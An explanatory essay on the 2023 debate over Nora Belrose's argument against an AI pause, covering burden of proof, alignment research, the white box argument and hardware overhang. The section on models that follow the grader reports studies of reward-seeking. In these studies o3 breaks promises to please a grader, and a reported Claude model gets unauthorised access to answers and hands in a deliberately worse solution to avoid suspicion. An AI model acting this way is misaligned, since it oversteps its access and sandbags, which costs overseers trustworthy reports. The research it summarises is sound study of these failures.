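# Nora Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" and the replies of pause advocates

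## The September 2023 debate and the two positions

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt or limit that governments place on training AI systems more powerful than a set level. Its supporters want to lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting global tyranny. In September 2023 Nora Belrose gave three reasons why a pause would raise that risk instead, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023). At the time, Belrose led work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI models, at the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The essay drew more than 160 comments. David Manheim, Holly Elmore and Rob Bensinger wrote for the other side in the same debate, though they wanted different things and disagreed with one another about several of them.

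### The open letter and the debate week

Calls for a pause reached a wide public through an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree to a pause quickly, governments should impose one. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first signatures on 29 March. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total has since reached 31,810.

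Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism doubted that the letter would stop anyone, but it had drawn attention to slowing AI down as a way to reduce existential risk, and he thought the idea needed developing. Eleven people agreed to debate it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. They were Belrose, Manheim, Elmore, Bensinger, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, Quintin Pope of Oregon State University, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab and an anonymous professor. All spoke for themselves, not their employers.

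West based the format loosely on Cato Unbound, an online magazine of essay exchanges. Manheim, Belrose and Larsen published the first essays on 16 September, and the plan was to add one essay a day after that. In *Pause For Thought*, the closing summary West had arranged, Scott Alexander (2023) wrote that most people "posted their manifesto and went home". The exception was the thread under Belrose's essay, which had 167 comments on the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page, compared with 10 under Manheim's.

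### Five things that "pause" could mean

Everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous, and Alexander found some agreement on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban new frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In practice, they would set a compute ceiling, a legal limit on the total number of calculations used to train a model (its training compute). A commenter in the thread put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Governments would also monitor the domestic trade in high-performance chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not join the pause.

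Past that point, the participants used "pause" to mean different policies. No one really defended the open letter's six-month halt, which Alexander called a "simple pause". He thought people had signed the letter to support one or another of the demands it combined. Most participants expected that labs would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Meanwhile, chips would improve, and anyone who ignored the halt would gain on those who observed it.

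A "surgical pause" would start just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study, and last slightly less than the leader's head start. Alexander's example was a pause of 1.9999 years if the West were two years ahead of China. A single leading lab could in principle pause this way on its own. But it is possible that nobody would recognise the right moment or know how large the lead is.

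Manheim and Larsen wanted a "regulatory pause", which would hold back frontier models until an agency existed to examine each one. Alexander expected such an agency to reject models when in doubt, as drug regulators do. That caution makes sense if AI could destroy the world, but not if the worst it can do is produce more spam.

Bensinger and Elmore came closest to a "total stop". The case for a total stop rests partly on deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI behaves well only while people can still correct it, and so passes a regulator's tests. Alexander thought a total stop might gain a few decades, after which better algorithms and chips would let people train powerful systems on ordinary computers. Belrose's "no pause" was the fifth position.

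Elmore objected to this classification in an email that Alexander published. She wrote that he had relied too much on opponents of a pause for his distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory pause. She said the people actually asking for a pause mostly wanted a long one, to give safety research time to succeed or regulation time to take hold, or at least to keep humanity alive if the technical problem had no solution. The Future of Life Institute later moved in the same direction. Its September 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, with no six-month limit.

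### Belrose's position

Belrose made three claims about the pause she expected governments to carry out, which she distinguished from the one its advocates would design. She thought it would weaken research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to try to do what their developers or users want, because researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4 or weaker. She thought ending the pause could cause a fast takeoff, in which capabilities rise so quickly that people have little time to notice and correct faults. The main cause would be hardware overhang, in which computing power gets cheaper during the pause and labs can use it all at once afterwards. She also expected development to move underground or to countries with looser rules.

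Belrose also made a "white box argument" that alignment is easier than pessimists believe, because developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, which they cannot do with a brain. If so, the extra time from a pause would be less valuable, and the pause's side effects would matter relatively more.

After readers misunderstood her, she added a note to the top of the essay calling her opposition "disjunctive". She thought an international pause, agreed by treaty among all countries able to build the most powerful AI, was very unlikely. She also thought that if one came about anyway, the power needed to enforce it would bring an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Showing that a treaty is feasible therefore answers only the first objection. The three claims above mostly concern a unilateral pause, which one or a few countries adopt while others carry on. Manheim complained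 that no one was proposing that.

Belrose did support some restrictions. In the thread she backed regulation that takes effect when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model, as well as the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for "foom liability", which would put extra legal liability on developers for harm from runaway AI. She was "not opposed" to American efforts to slow other states, depending on the details, and she called slowing AI in general a more reasonable position than a moratorium. She leaned towards openness on publishing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but had reservations about misuse.

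A commenter on West's announcement thought regulation by testing differed from a pause mainly in timing. If a test finds a dangerous capability, someone still has to stop, and getting thousands of people and several governments to stop takes time. Another commenter answered that tests produce evidence along the way, and that the right results could persuade sceptics like himself. Both points seem correct. Belrose's preferred rule could also lead to a halt, but the halt would depend on a finding about a particular model.

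### What the advocates asked for

Manheim, who works at the research organisation ALTER, began his essay *What's in a Pause?* by conceding many of the objections to a pause. He wrote that nobody could monitor an immediate, temporary pause, let alone enforce it. A company or country that announced a halt on its own would not be credible without assurances, would not end the race, and would give an advantage to the least responsible developers. He knew of no concrete pause proposal that he could support as things stood. He also did not want to withdraw existing systems or stop academic research on them.

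Manheim wanted governments to immediately set up the systems that a later ban would need. He said they should require developers to register models larger than GPT-3 and give details in advance of the training data, the safeguards against misuse and the expected capabilities. They should also enforce existing laws against market manipulation, election interference and help with biological weapons, which apply whether or not someone uses AI. He wanted the law to settle whether the developer, the application maker or the user is responsible for such misuse. A commenter objected that some of his examples involved special-purpose models, such as one for designing toxic chemicals, which a limit on frontier models would not affect. Manheim replied that tracking compute was necessary for both. That supports monitoring, but it does not answer the objection, and these present harms remain weak evidence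 for limiting the largest models.

Manheim's boldest proposal was that every country immediately pass a law that would, from 2025, ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body with the power to refuse had reviewed it. The ban would cover every such system until that body existed. He proposed this because he feared that disputes over jobs and copyright would otherwise draw attention away from the larger risks. The law would also mean that large training runs stopped, rather than continued, if diplomats failed to agree.

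Elmore, a campaigner who had come to AI from animal advocacy, asked for more. In *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* she called for a global, indefinite moratorium on frontier models "until it is safe to proceed". Much of the essay is about tactics. She argued that people worried about AI had relied on an "inside game" of jobs at AI companies and quiet influence in government, and had neglected the "outside game" of protests and public campaigns. She expected the two to help each other, as they had in animal welfare, where companies concede more to moderate groups when radical ones are also pressing them. She also thought the slogan "Pause AI" was hard to misread, whereas "align AI" or "regulate AI" could end up as almost any policy. She worried most that one political party might adopt the cause and the other would then turn against it.

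Her evidence that the public would listen came from polls. In the week after the open letter, YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent of American adults in favour of a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51 per cent. An August poll found 58 per cent in favour of a six-month pause. Supporting a six-month pause does not imply supporting an indefinite global halt, and the polls cannot show how many people would keep supporting a halt as its downsides grew.

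Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, gave the bleakest reason for stopping. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was studying the alignment problem long before modern language models existed. He wrote that humanity is "radically unprepared" on a technical level for smarter-than-human AI, and that once such systems exist, there will be very little time to learn how to make them safe before they spread and cause extinction. He wanted a long pause under a multilateral agreement, and would back almost any proposal that stopped progress towards such systems.

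Bensinger therefore disagreed with Manheim about smaller steps. Manheim thought a voluntary halt would likely be a smokescreen, but Bensinger said a concrete, detailed promise from a lab such as DeepMind could make him 75 per cent confident that it had stopped, though not 95 per cent. He was also not persuaded that a halt favours reckless developers. A careful lab might avoid destroying the world with its own system, he argued, but it could not safely use that system to prevent others from building theirs, so staying open would help no more than closing.

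Manheim sided with Belrose against short pauses. In his example, dangerous AI is three years away and safety work has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in that time. A two-year pause that leaves only 18 months of usable time afterwards, with faster and less orderly progress, might cut that chance to 10 per cent. The reply in defence of Bensinger's view was that three years gives no real prospect of success either way, so even six extra months for governments to act are worth having. Both sides' arithmetic is fine, but they disagree about the starting figure. Manheim doubted that anyone could justify being so sure of failure.

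### Who has to prove what

Belrose opened her essay by stating that, since governments do not halt most new technologies, "the burden of proof is on those who advocate for such a moratorium". She added that they must make it clear that the benefits would significantly outweigh the costs. Elmore replied in the thread: "You could have stopped here. This is our crux." A crux is a disagreement whose resolution would change someone's conclusion. Elmore's stated aim as a campaigner was to make AI companies prove their products safe, rather than leave everyone else to prove them dangerous.

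Belrose's premise depends on what one compares AI with, and another commenter tried two comparisons. One was that we do not usually bring life forms more intelligent than us to live with us, so perhaps the burden of proof lies on those who want to. The other was that we do not usually stop people from writing computer programs, so perhaps the burden lies on those who want to stop them, which is where Belrose put it. Both observations are true, but neither shows which comparison is right.

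Elmore (2023), in *The "technology" bucket error*, rejected the comparison between AI and technology in general. She had written the essay in July and reposted it on 21 September because of comments on her debate entry. A bucket error is treating separate questions as one, as when the child in the original example thinks a spelling mistake means she cannot be a writer. Elmore argued that "technology" lumps together ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, and that their average record is little help in predicting the effects of a new technology. She added that people who cite that record tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments have restricted without holding the world back. In her view, AI could be classed just as accurately as a "weapon" or, later, an "alien mind".

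Barnett agreed with most of this but defended a weaker rule. He treated "technological progress is good" like "lying is bad", as a claim that is usually true and worth keeping until strong evidence overrides it. When Elmore asked why AI was not already an exception, he said he had seen no good argument that ordinary business incentives lead to catastrophe by default. Julian Hazell then pointed out that the default outcome may not be what matters. Someone who expects a 90 per cent chance of wonderful results and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe can agree that AI fits the general trend and still find the risk far too high, given the stakes and the difficulty of reversing course. Barnett conceded that existential risk from AI was "way too high" and said he strongly supported careful regulation. So even if technology's good record suggests that AI will most likely turn out well, it does not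 decide whether to restrict AI, because the case for a pause rests on less likely outcomes.

Participants in the thread also argued over how much benefit advocates of a pause must show. One commenter called Belrose's demand for clearly superior benefits an invalid deduction, arguing that a government should act whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected costs, even slightly. The reply was a thought experiment in which a national leader considers censoring a radical professor whose views seem worthless. An adviser calculates that censorship would do slightly more good than harm, and the leader can find no flaw in the calculation. Most people would still refuse, because calculations like this tend to miss things, such as other professors with worthwhile views staying silent. A rule against banning technologies on abstract grounds might deserve the same respect as a rule against censorship.

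The first commenter was not persuaded, and argued that you would drop a gun if your best estimate was that it had a 51 per cent chance of firing in your face and a 49 per cent chance of hitting the tiger you need to eat. In the commenter's view, anyone who suspects that estimates in favour of bans run too high should correct for that and then weigh benefits and drawbacks evenly.

These two positions are closer than they sound, as a little algebra shows. Suppose bans on technologies do harm $m$ on average, and their true net benefit varies around that average with standard deviation $s$. An analyst estimates the net benefit of one particular ban as $x$, with an error of standard deviation $e$. If both spreads follow the normal bell curve, the best guess at the true value, given the estimate, is

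$$\frac{s^2x - e^2m}{s^2+e^2},$$

which is positive only when $x > m\,e^2/s^2$. Someone who simply follows expected value will therefore demand a margin, and a larger one where estimates are poor. If $e$ equals $s$, the ban has to look beneficial by the whole amount $m$. If technologies differ from one another three times as much as the estimates err, a ninth of $m$ is enough. Elmore's essay amounts to a claim that $s$ is large, because technologies have so little in common, or that $m$ comes from the wrong class of things. Belrose can reply that $e$ is large too, since nobody has much practice at forecasting the effects of an AI pause.

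Elmore wanted the discussion to start from a world that does not build smarter-than-human AI. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but gave a world without AI more than a 50 per cent chance of ruin or steep decline within a century, mainly from engineered pathogens and failing institutions. He offered these as personal guesses, and Elmore thought he took AI development too much for granted. Still, anyone who asks developers to prove that building AI is safe also needs some view of the risks of not building it.

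Elsewhere in the debate, a commenter proposed dividing the burden of proof. Critics of a technology should have to show that it could be dangerous in principle, which the commenter said they had done for AI, and makers should then have to show that each particular system is safe. The commenter argued that people should not have needed to see Hiroshima before asking the builders of nuclear weapons about accidents. A reply accepted the division but argued that it supports an agency that judges individual systems rather than a general pause, which seems to ask developers to prove AI safe in the abstract. Manheim's review body would judge individual systems, and Belrose's capability tests would do some of this. They differ on large models that no one has yet examined, which Manheim would ban. Looking back on the week, Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions and not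 values, since people who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause and most pessimists seemed open to evidence that a specific system was safe.

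## Whether a pause would weaken alignment research

Belrose argued that almost nobody gets a complex system right on the first attempt, so engineers make it reliable by watching what it does, correcting it and trying again. A pause in 2023 would have broken this feedback loop, she argued, by leaving researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4, which developers could "already align pretty well". She cited the years before 2020, when researchers had no such models, as an example of what happens without that feedback.

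Belrose also thought that alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable. Her main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common. RLHF turned raw language models into helpful assistants, so it counts as progress in both alignment and capabilities. A government that pauses capabilities research may therefore pause alignment research too.

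One commenter accepted that a pause would weaken alignment research but asked why that mattered. If capabilities and alignment research both stopped, the commenter argued, AI would not outpace people's ability to control it, and governments would gain time to write rules. Another asked how stronger models could make people safer overall, since the gain to research would have to exceed the added danger. When someone referred him to Anthropic's published argument that safety researchers must work with frontier models, he replied that this was a reason to give them the best existing model, not to build a better one.

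### Jailbreaks and the meaning of "aligned"

In 2023 users could easily "jailbreak" GPT-4, or manipulate it into producing harmful text. Belrose considered this a failure of adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate manipulation) rather than alignment. She used a definition from Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, under which an assistant is aligned if it is trying its hardest to do what its operator wants. People can also trick a human assistant who meets this definition. By this standard, she found it hard to imagine a substantially more aligned GPT-4. She also thought that work against jailbreaks could do harm by teaching a model to treat its users as adversaries. Her example was a real exchange in which Microsoft's Bing Chat ranked its own rules above not harming the user.

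A commenter replied that GPT-4 was safe only because it was weak. The commenter argued that if a superintelligent system obeys anyone who can manipulate it, one malicious user is enough to kill everybody, whatever researchers call the fault. Belrose's distinction seems sound to me as a definition, but it doesn't help her case much, because robustness was plainly unsolved in GPT-4 and researchers confined to that model could at least have worked on that.

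Other commenters doubted that GPT-4's good behaviour was strong evidence of alignment, because RLHF might only teach a model to play a nicer character, without making it adopt the goals behind the behaviour. Belrose answered that to "internalize" a goal just means to keep pursuing it in new situations, which experiments can measure. She expected good results because neural networks tend to learn simple functions. But people can still judge most of what GPT-4 writes, and as models surpass them, this will get harder and their ratings will become a worse guide for training. Both sides can use this objection, because if the serious faults appear only in stronger models, researchers need those models to study the faults, but those are also the models that could do the damage.

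### The record before 2020

Belrose wrote that before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and the occasional toy experiment. She said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger's employer, had admitted that its efforts "utterly failed". She also dismissed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's "assistance games", a research programme on AI systems that learn what a person wants while helping them. She expected a pause to bring another such "winter", in which false but plausible speculation becomes orthodoxy because no experiment can refute it.

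Belrose's sources supported less than she claimed. She had cited Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, for the view that assistance games were now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Shah replied that this did not accurately describe his view. He explained that assistance games are about what an AI system should do and deep learning is a way to make it do that, so researchers can combine them, as he and his colleagues had. He thought ChatGPT looked a lot like the assistants the theory described, though he doubted that the theory had influenced it, and he was mildly against further work on the programme. Alex Turner, whom Belrose had also cited, said through another commenter that he thought the programme mostly irrelevant, "with moderate confidence".

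Someone else checked the five links Belrose gave to support her charge that theorists had spread misleading ideas, and judged that none of them did. Readers of Bostrom pointed out that he discusses AI systems that learn their values, and systems that behave well while weak in order to strike later. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought that MIRI's admission was partly facetious and that its other work had continued.

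Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, later hosted a revised version of the essay on his blog. In that version, Belrose wrote only that researchers were still pursuing assistance games and had not significantly integrated them into modern systems. She also narrowed her complaint about Bostrom to his view that specifying human values is the fundamental problem, but left the sentence about MIRI unchanged.

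Even if Belrose's citations were perfect, the history would not show that a pause would weaken alignment research. One commenter accepted that early research was less useful than today's but denied that a pause would bring back the cause. Early researchers did not know what kind of system they would have to align. Most researchers now expect it to use deep learning, so what they learn from GPT-4 should at least partly carry over. Very few people also worked on the problem then. An interpretability researcher who sided with Belrose said he would trade ten years of pre-2018 research for one year of current progress, but in September 2023 "current progress" meant work on models that a pause would have left in place.

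Some replies also pointed to a backlog of alignment research that didn't require more capable models. A commenter guessed that GPT-4 alone could support hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experiments. Another said that interpretability researchers were still struggling with models the size of GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Byrnes, who was weakly against a pause, said his own research needed no new capabilities.

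Belrose then clarified that she expected researchers' work to become "considerably lower quality", but did not "literally believe" that they would go back to pure theory.

That is a much weaker claim, because poor research still adds something. Suppose a year of research during a pause is worth a fraction $q$ of a normal year. The pause lasts $T$ years, and faster progress afterwards takes away $c$ of the normal years that researchers would otherwise have had before dangerous AI arrives. The pause then adds to alignment research in total whenever

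$$qT > c.$$

A four-year pause with research at a quarter of its usual value adds the equivalent of one normal year, so it helps unless the rush afterwards loses more than that. For a pause to set alignment back, either the value of research during the pause, $q$, must be negative because false ideas do harm, or the loss from the rush, $c$, must be large. Belrose suggested that the early theorists may have done net harm, but this part of her history has the weakest sources. The size of $c$ depends on her separate prediction of a fast takeoff. The loss could be large, because the years just before dangerous AI, when researchers have the strongest models to study, are probably worth more than average. She also allowed that a pause might be good for alignment research and still bad for humanity because of its other effects.

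### The white box argument

Belrose's reason for expecting alignment to be fairly easy, and extra research time to be worth less, was the way developers train neural networks. A network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of numbers, its weights $w$. Developers choose a measure of error $E(w)$, such as how badly the network does on a set of examples. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates the gradient $\nabla E(w)$, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the error fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way,

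$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\nabla E(w),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this until performance stops improving.

Belrose considered gradient descent "almost impossible to trick" because its calculation includes every weight in the network. If a network were secretly planning murder, the planning would take up part of the network without earning better ratings from people. Gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well, so she expected training to make such plans less likely.

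Nobody can read and adjust the connections throughout a brain as developers can in an artificial neural network. Scanners record blood flow or coarse electrical activity, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Parents have to rely on example, reward and punishment, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. Most people still turn out reasonably well, which Belrose attributed partly to the brain's innate reward system. This system adjusts neural circuits directly, using signals simple enough to fit in the genome, and reliably produces empathy, parental instinct and a desire for revenge. AI developers can use far more sophisticated signals, so she thought they should be able to instil the values they want, at least in AI of roughly human ability.

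One commenter replied that the main reason few people become a threat to humanity is that few are able to. He said he would trust very few people with a thousand times normal human abilities.

Byrnes objected to the term "white box". In his analogy, someone walking past a dumpster containing a suitcase full of money "can" take the money with almost no effort, but doesn't because they don't know it is there. He wrote that a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Interpretability researchers spend months working out what small parts of old models do, so he called it "crazy" to say that anyone could analyse a model with essentially no effort.

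Belrose, who did such research for a living, answered that gradient-based training costs almost nothing to run and is enough for "good-enough alignment". She called interpretability "icing on the cake" and was pessimistic about the kind that traces individual circuits. She said that, given a trillion weights, she could retrain the network to do many different things. If she feared that something nasty had survived the retraining, she could have that network generate text and train a fresh one on it. Byrnes said that a network can be easy to shape without being easy to understand.

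I think Byrnes was right about the word, but Belrose's argument requires only that training on behaviour also reliably produces good motives. Neither had much evidence in 2023 about whether it does.

### Models that follow the grader

Newer models have gone through long periods of reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This can produce a model that does what its developers want, or a "reward-seeker" that does whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell the two apart by their behaviour.

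Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

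| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared in style choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership, but their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained copies of a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points,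 compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and OpenAI did not release the versions of o3 without safety training. But Højmark and colleagues also collected cases from later models. In one, a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

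These results go against part of Belrose's argument. She was right that a network cannot hide its workings from gradient descent, but gradient descent only acts on what changes the score. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as well as an aligned model, so training does not penalise it.

A trait does not even have to be useful in order to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulated training run in which the reward depended only on the quality of each action. The researchers added a trait that had no effect on reward but tended to occur in better actions, and it became more common anyway. When they tied it to worse actions, it became rarer. They predicted this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

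$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f, z)}{\bar f}.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average level of the trait, $f$ is how strongly training favours each response, $\bar f$ is the average of $f$, and the covariance measures how closely the trait and $f$ vary together. Suppose 10 per cent of responses show the trait and training favours those responses by a factor of 1.2. The covariance is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.018$ and $\bar f$ is 1.02, so after one round the share is about 11.8 per cent. The share would rise even if the trait did nothing to improve the answers and merely accompanied good ones. Training would therefore not necessarily remove Belrose's secret plotter just because plotting earns no reward. The equation partly supports her argument, though, because a trait that no response shows has zero covariance and cannot grow.

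Belrose can also point to a more encouraging result from OpenAI, which trained a model with reinforcement learning on realistic conversations that tested honesty, fairness, openness to correction and similar traits. The model did better than one trained with equal compute on over 80 per cent of more than 50 independent tests of alignment and good behaviour, which is the generalisation Belrose expected. However, Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seekers also tend to do well on such tests, which makes the result less reassuring.

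The work of Højmark and colleagues supports another part of the white box argument. Researchers can copy a model, give the copies opposite beliefs and compare what they do, which no psychologist can do with a person. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's results from looking inside its models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking account of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. Access to the internals does help, but here the help came from reading them, which Belrose had treated as a bonus.

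### Did the findings need frontier models?

A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have ruled out the experiment on o3, and weaker models may not be a good substitute. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The project was small and tested only one model, so it cannot show whether model size, the amount of training or something else made the difference. Still, the result is what Belrose would predict. Someone who had only Olmo 3 might have concluded that there was no problem.

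Theory did better than Belrose would predict. Ajeya Cotra described reward-seeking models in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith did so in 2023, before anyone could measure the tendency in o3. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more diverse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which the team checked on several models and training set-ups. The Price equation work used small language models. Researchers could have done much of this during a pause, though without o3 they would have had less idea whether it mattered in practice.

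The effect of a pause also depends on when it begins. OpenAI released o3 in 2025 and had stronger models by July 2026, when Højmark and colleagues published their study of it. They were still learning important things from a model behind the frontier, as the commenters who spoke of a backlog would expect. A pause that began in 2026 would have let them continue. Belrose's argument was therefore strongest for the pause debated in 2023, and it weakens as the models available during a pause become more capable.

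A pause in 2023 would also have prevented the training run that made o3 follow its grader. Researchers would have had less reward-seeking to worry about, although they would also have known less about it. Belrose would reply that someone will train such models eventually, and that it is better to encounter the fault early, while people can still correct it. But they can correct it only if they notice it. Her feedback loop begins with accurately evaluating a model's behavior, which is harder when the model has learned to satisfy its graders, with or without a pause.

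## Whether ending a pause would cause a sudden jump in capabilities

Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, each new system is only modestly more powerful than the last, and researchers can use well-tested AI systems to help align it. In a fast takeoff, the new system may be much smarter than its developers and all the AI they trust combined, and they may get only one attempt to align it.

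Belrose expected a pause to turn gradual progress into a sudden jump in capabilities because of hardware overhang, meaning that computing power would get cheaper during the pause and labs could use it all at once when the pause ended. She doubted that governments would end a pause slowly and carefully, because the pause would have become a culture war issue and rival countries would be catching up. In her opening summary, she also warned that a fast takeoff would concentrate immense power in a few AI systems, but a commenter pointed out that the essay never really discusses this.

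Her main evidence for gradual progress was that capabilities follow a power law in training compute. If $L$ is a model's error and $C$ its training compute, then roughly

$$L \propto C^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is small. With $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, 16 times the compute cuts the error by only 13 per cent. This supports her view that progress is gradual by default but weakens her prediction of a jump, because the same diminishing returns apply to compute that arrives all at once after a pause. Belrose could reply that speed matters more than size, since researchers would face in one step what they would normally face in several. The overhang therefore has to be large compared with the normal pace of progress.

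### How much would build up

Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After $t$ years the gain is $2^{t/2.5}$, which is 16-fold after ten years and 256-fold after twenty. But few people in 2023 were proposing a fixed ten-year pause. The gain would be only 1.15-fold after the six-month pause in the open letter, and 1.7-fold after two years.

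Chips have improved faster since then. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023 and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

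Better algorithms also let labs do more with the same chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

| What grows | Growth per year | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
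| Chip performance per dollar, as Belrose assumed | 1.32× | 1.15× | 1.7× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.2× | 2.2× |
| World AI computing capacity | 3.3× | 1.8× | 11× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 1.7× | 9× |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5× | 2.2× | 25× |

These rows overlap, since total capacity grows partly because chips improve, but Belrose chose the slowest trend. Labs have increased training compute mostly by spending more, with the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year. If a lab came out of a two-year pause with its old budget, cheaper chips would give it 2.2 times the compute, or about six months of normal growth. Even the 16-fold gain that Belrose expected after ten years equals about 21 months of growth at the recent rate.

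The jump could be much larger if companies kept buying chips during the pause. They would have a reason to, because they also use chips to run existing models for customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. After a pause, these developers could also rent some of the chips they weren't already using.

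The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, each of which can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed, it could carry out roughly $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, or about 260 times GPT-4's training compute. Under Belrose's formula, a gap that large would take twenty years to develop, but companies built the capacity for it in less than four. If a pause had held models at GPT-4's level since 2023 while construction continued, ending it could have caused a very large jump in capabilities. However, companies built much of this capacity because they expected to train and sell better models, so they would probably have built less during a pause.

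However, a compute ceiling doesn't hold back gains from better algorithms. If someone finds a way to train a better model with the same compute, labs can use it immediately and stay under the limit. They can also run existing models for longer on each problem, which becomes more affordable as chips get cheaper. Belrose used this to show that capabilities would keep rising during a pause, but it also means that some of the improvement would be gradual.

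The estimates of algorithmic progress are also very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a separate estimate of 3.2-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a far higher figure, but it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

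Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that some improvements help large models far more than small ones. The move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute. Researchers under a low compute ceiling might overlook such an improvement, or find it but not see its full effect until the ceiling rises. Apart from such improvements, the main source of overhang under a compute ceiling is the growing number of chips, not their falling price.

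### Pauses designed to avoid a jump

Greg Colbourn, who was campaigning for a global stop to frontier AI, answered in the thread that any serious pause would be indefinite. Governments would lift it only when there was worldwide agreement on a way to make AI safe. He thought many objections wrongly assumed a fixed time limit. If such a pause held, the overhang would still exist, but it would do little harm, because labs would know how to control what they built with it. But Belrose's argument was about pauses that collapse, and the overhang keeps growing during a pause, so one that collapsed after ten years would cause a larger jump than one that collapsed after two.

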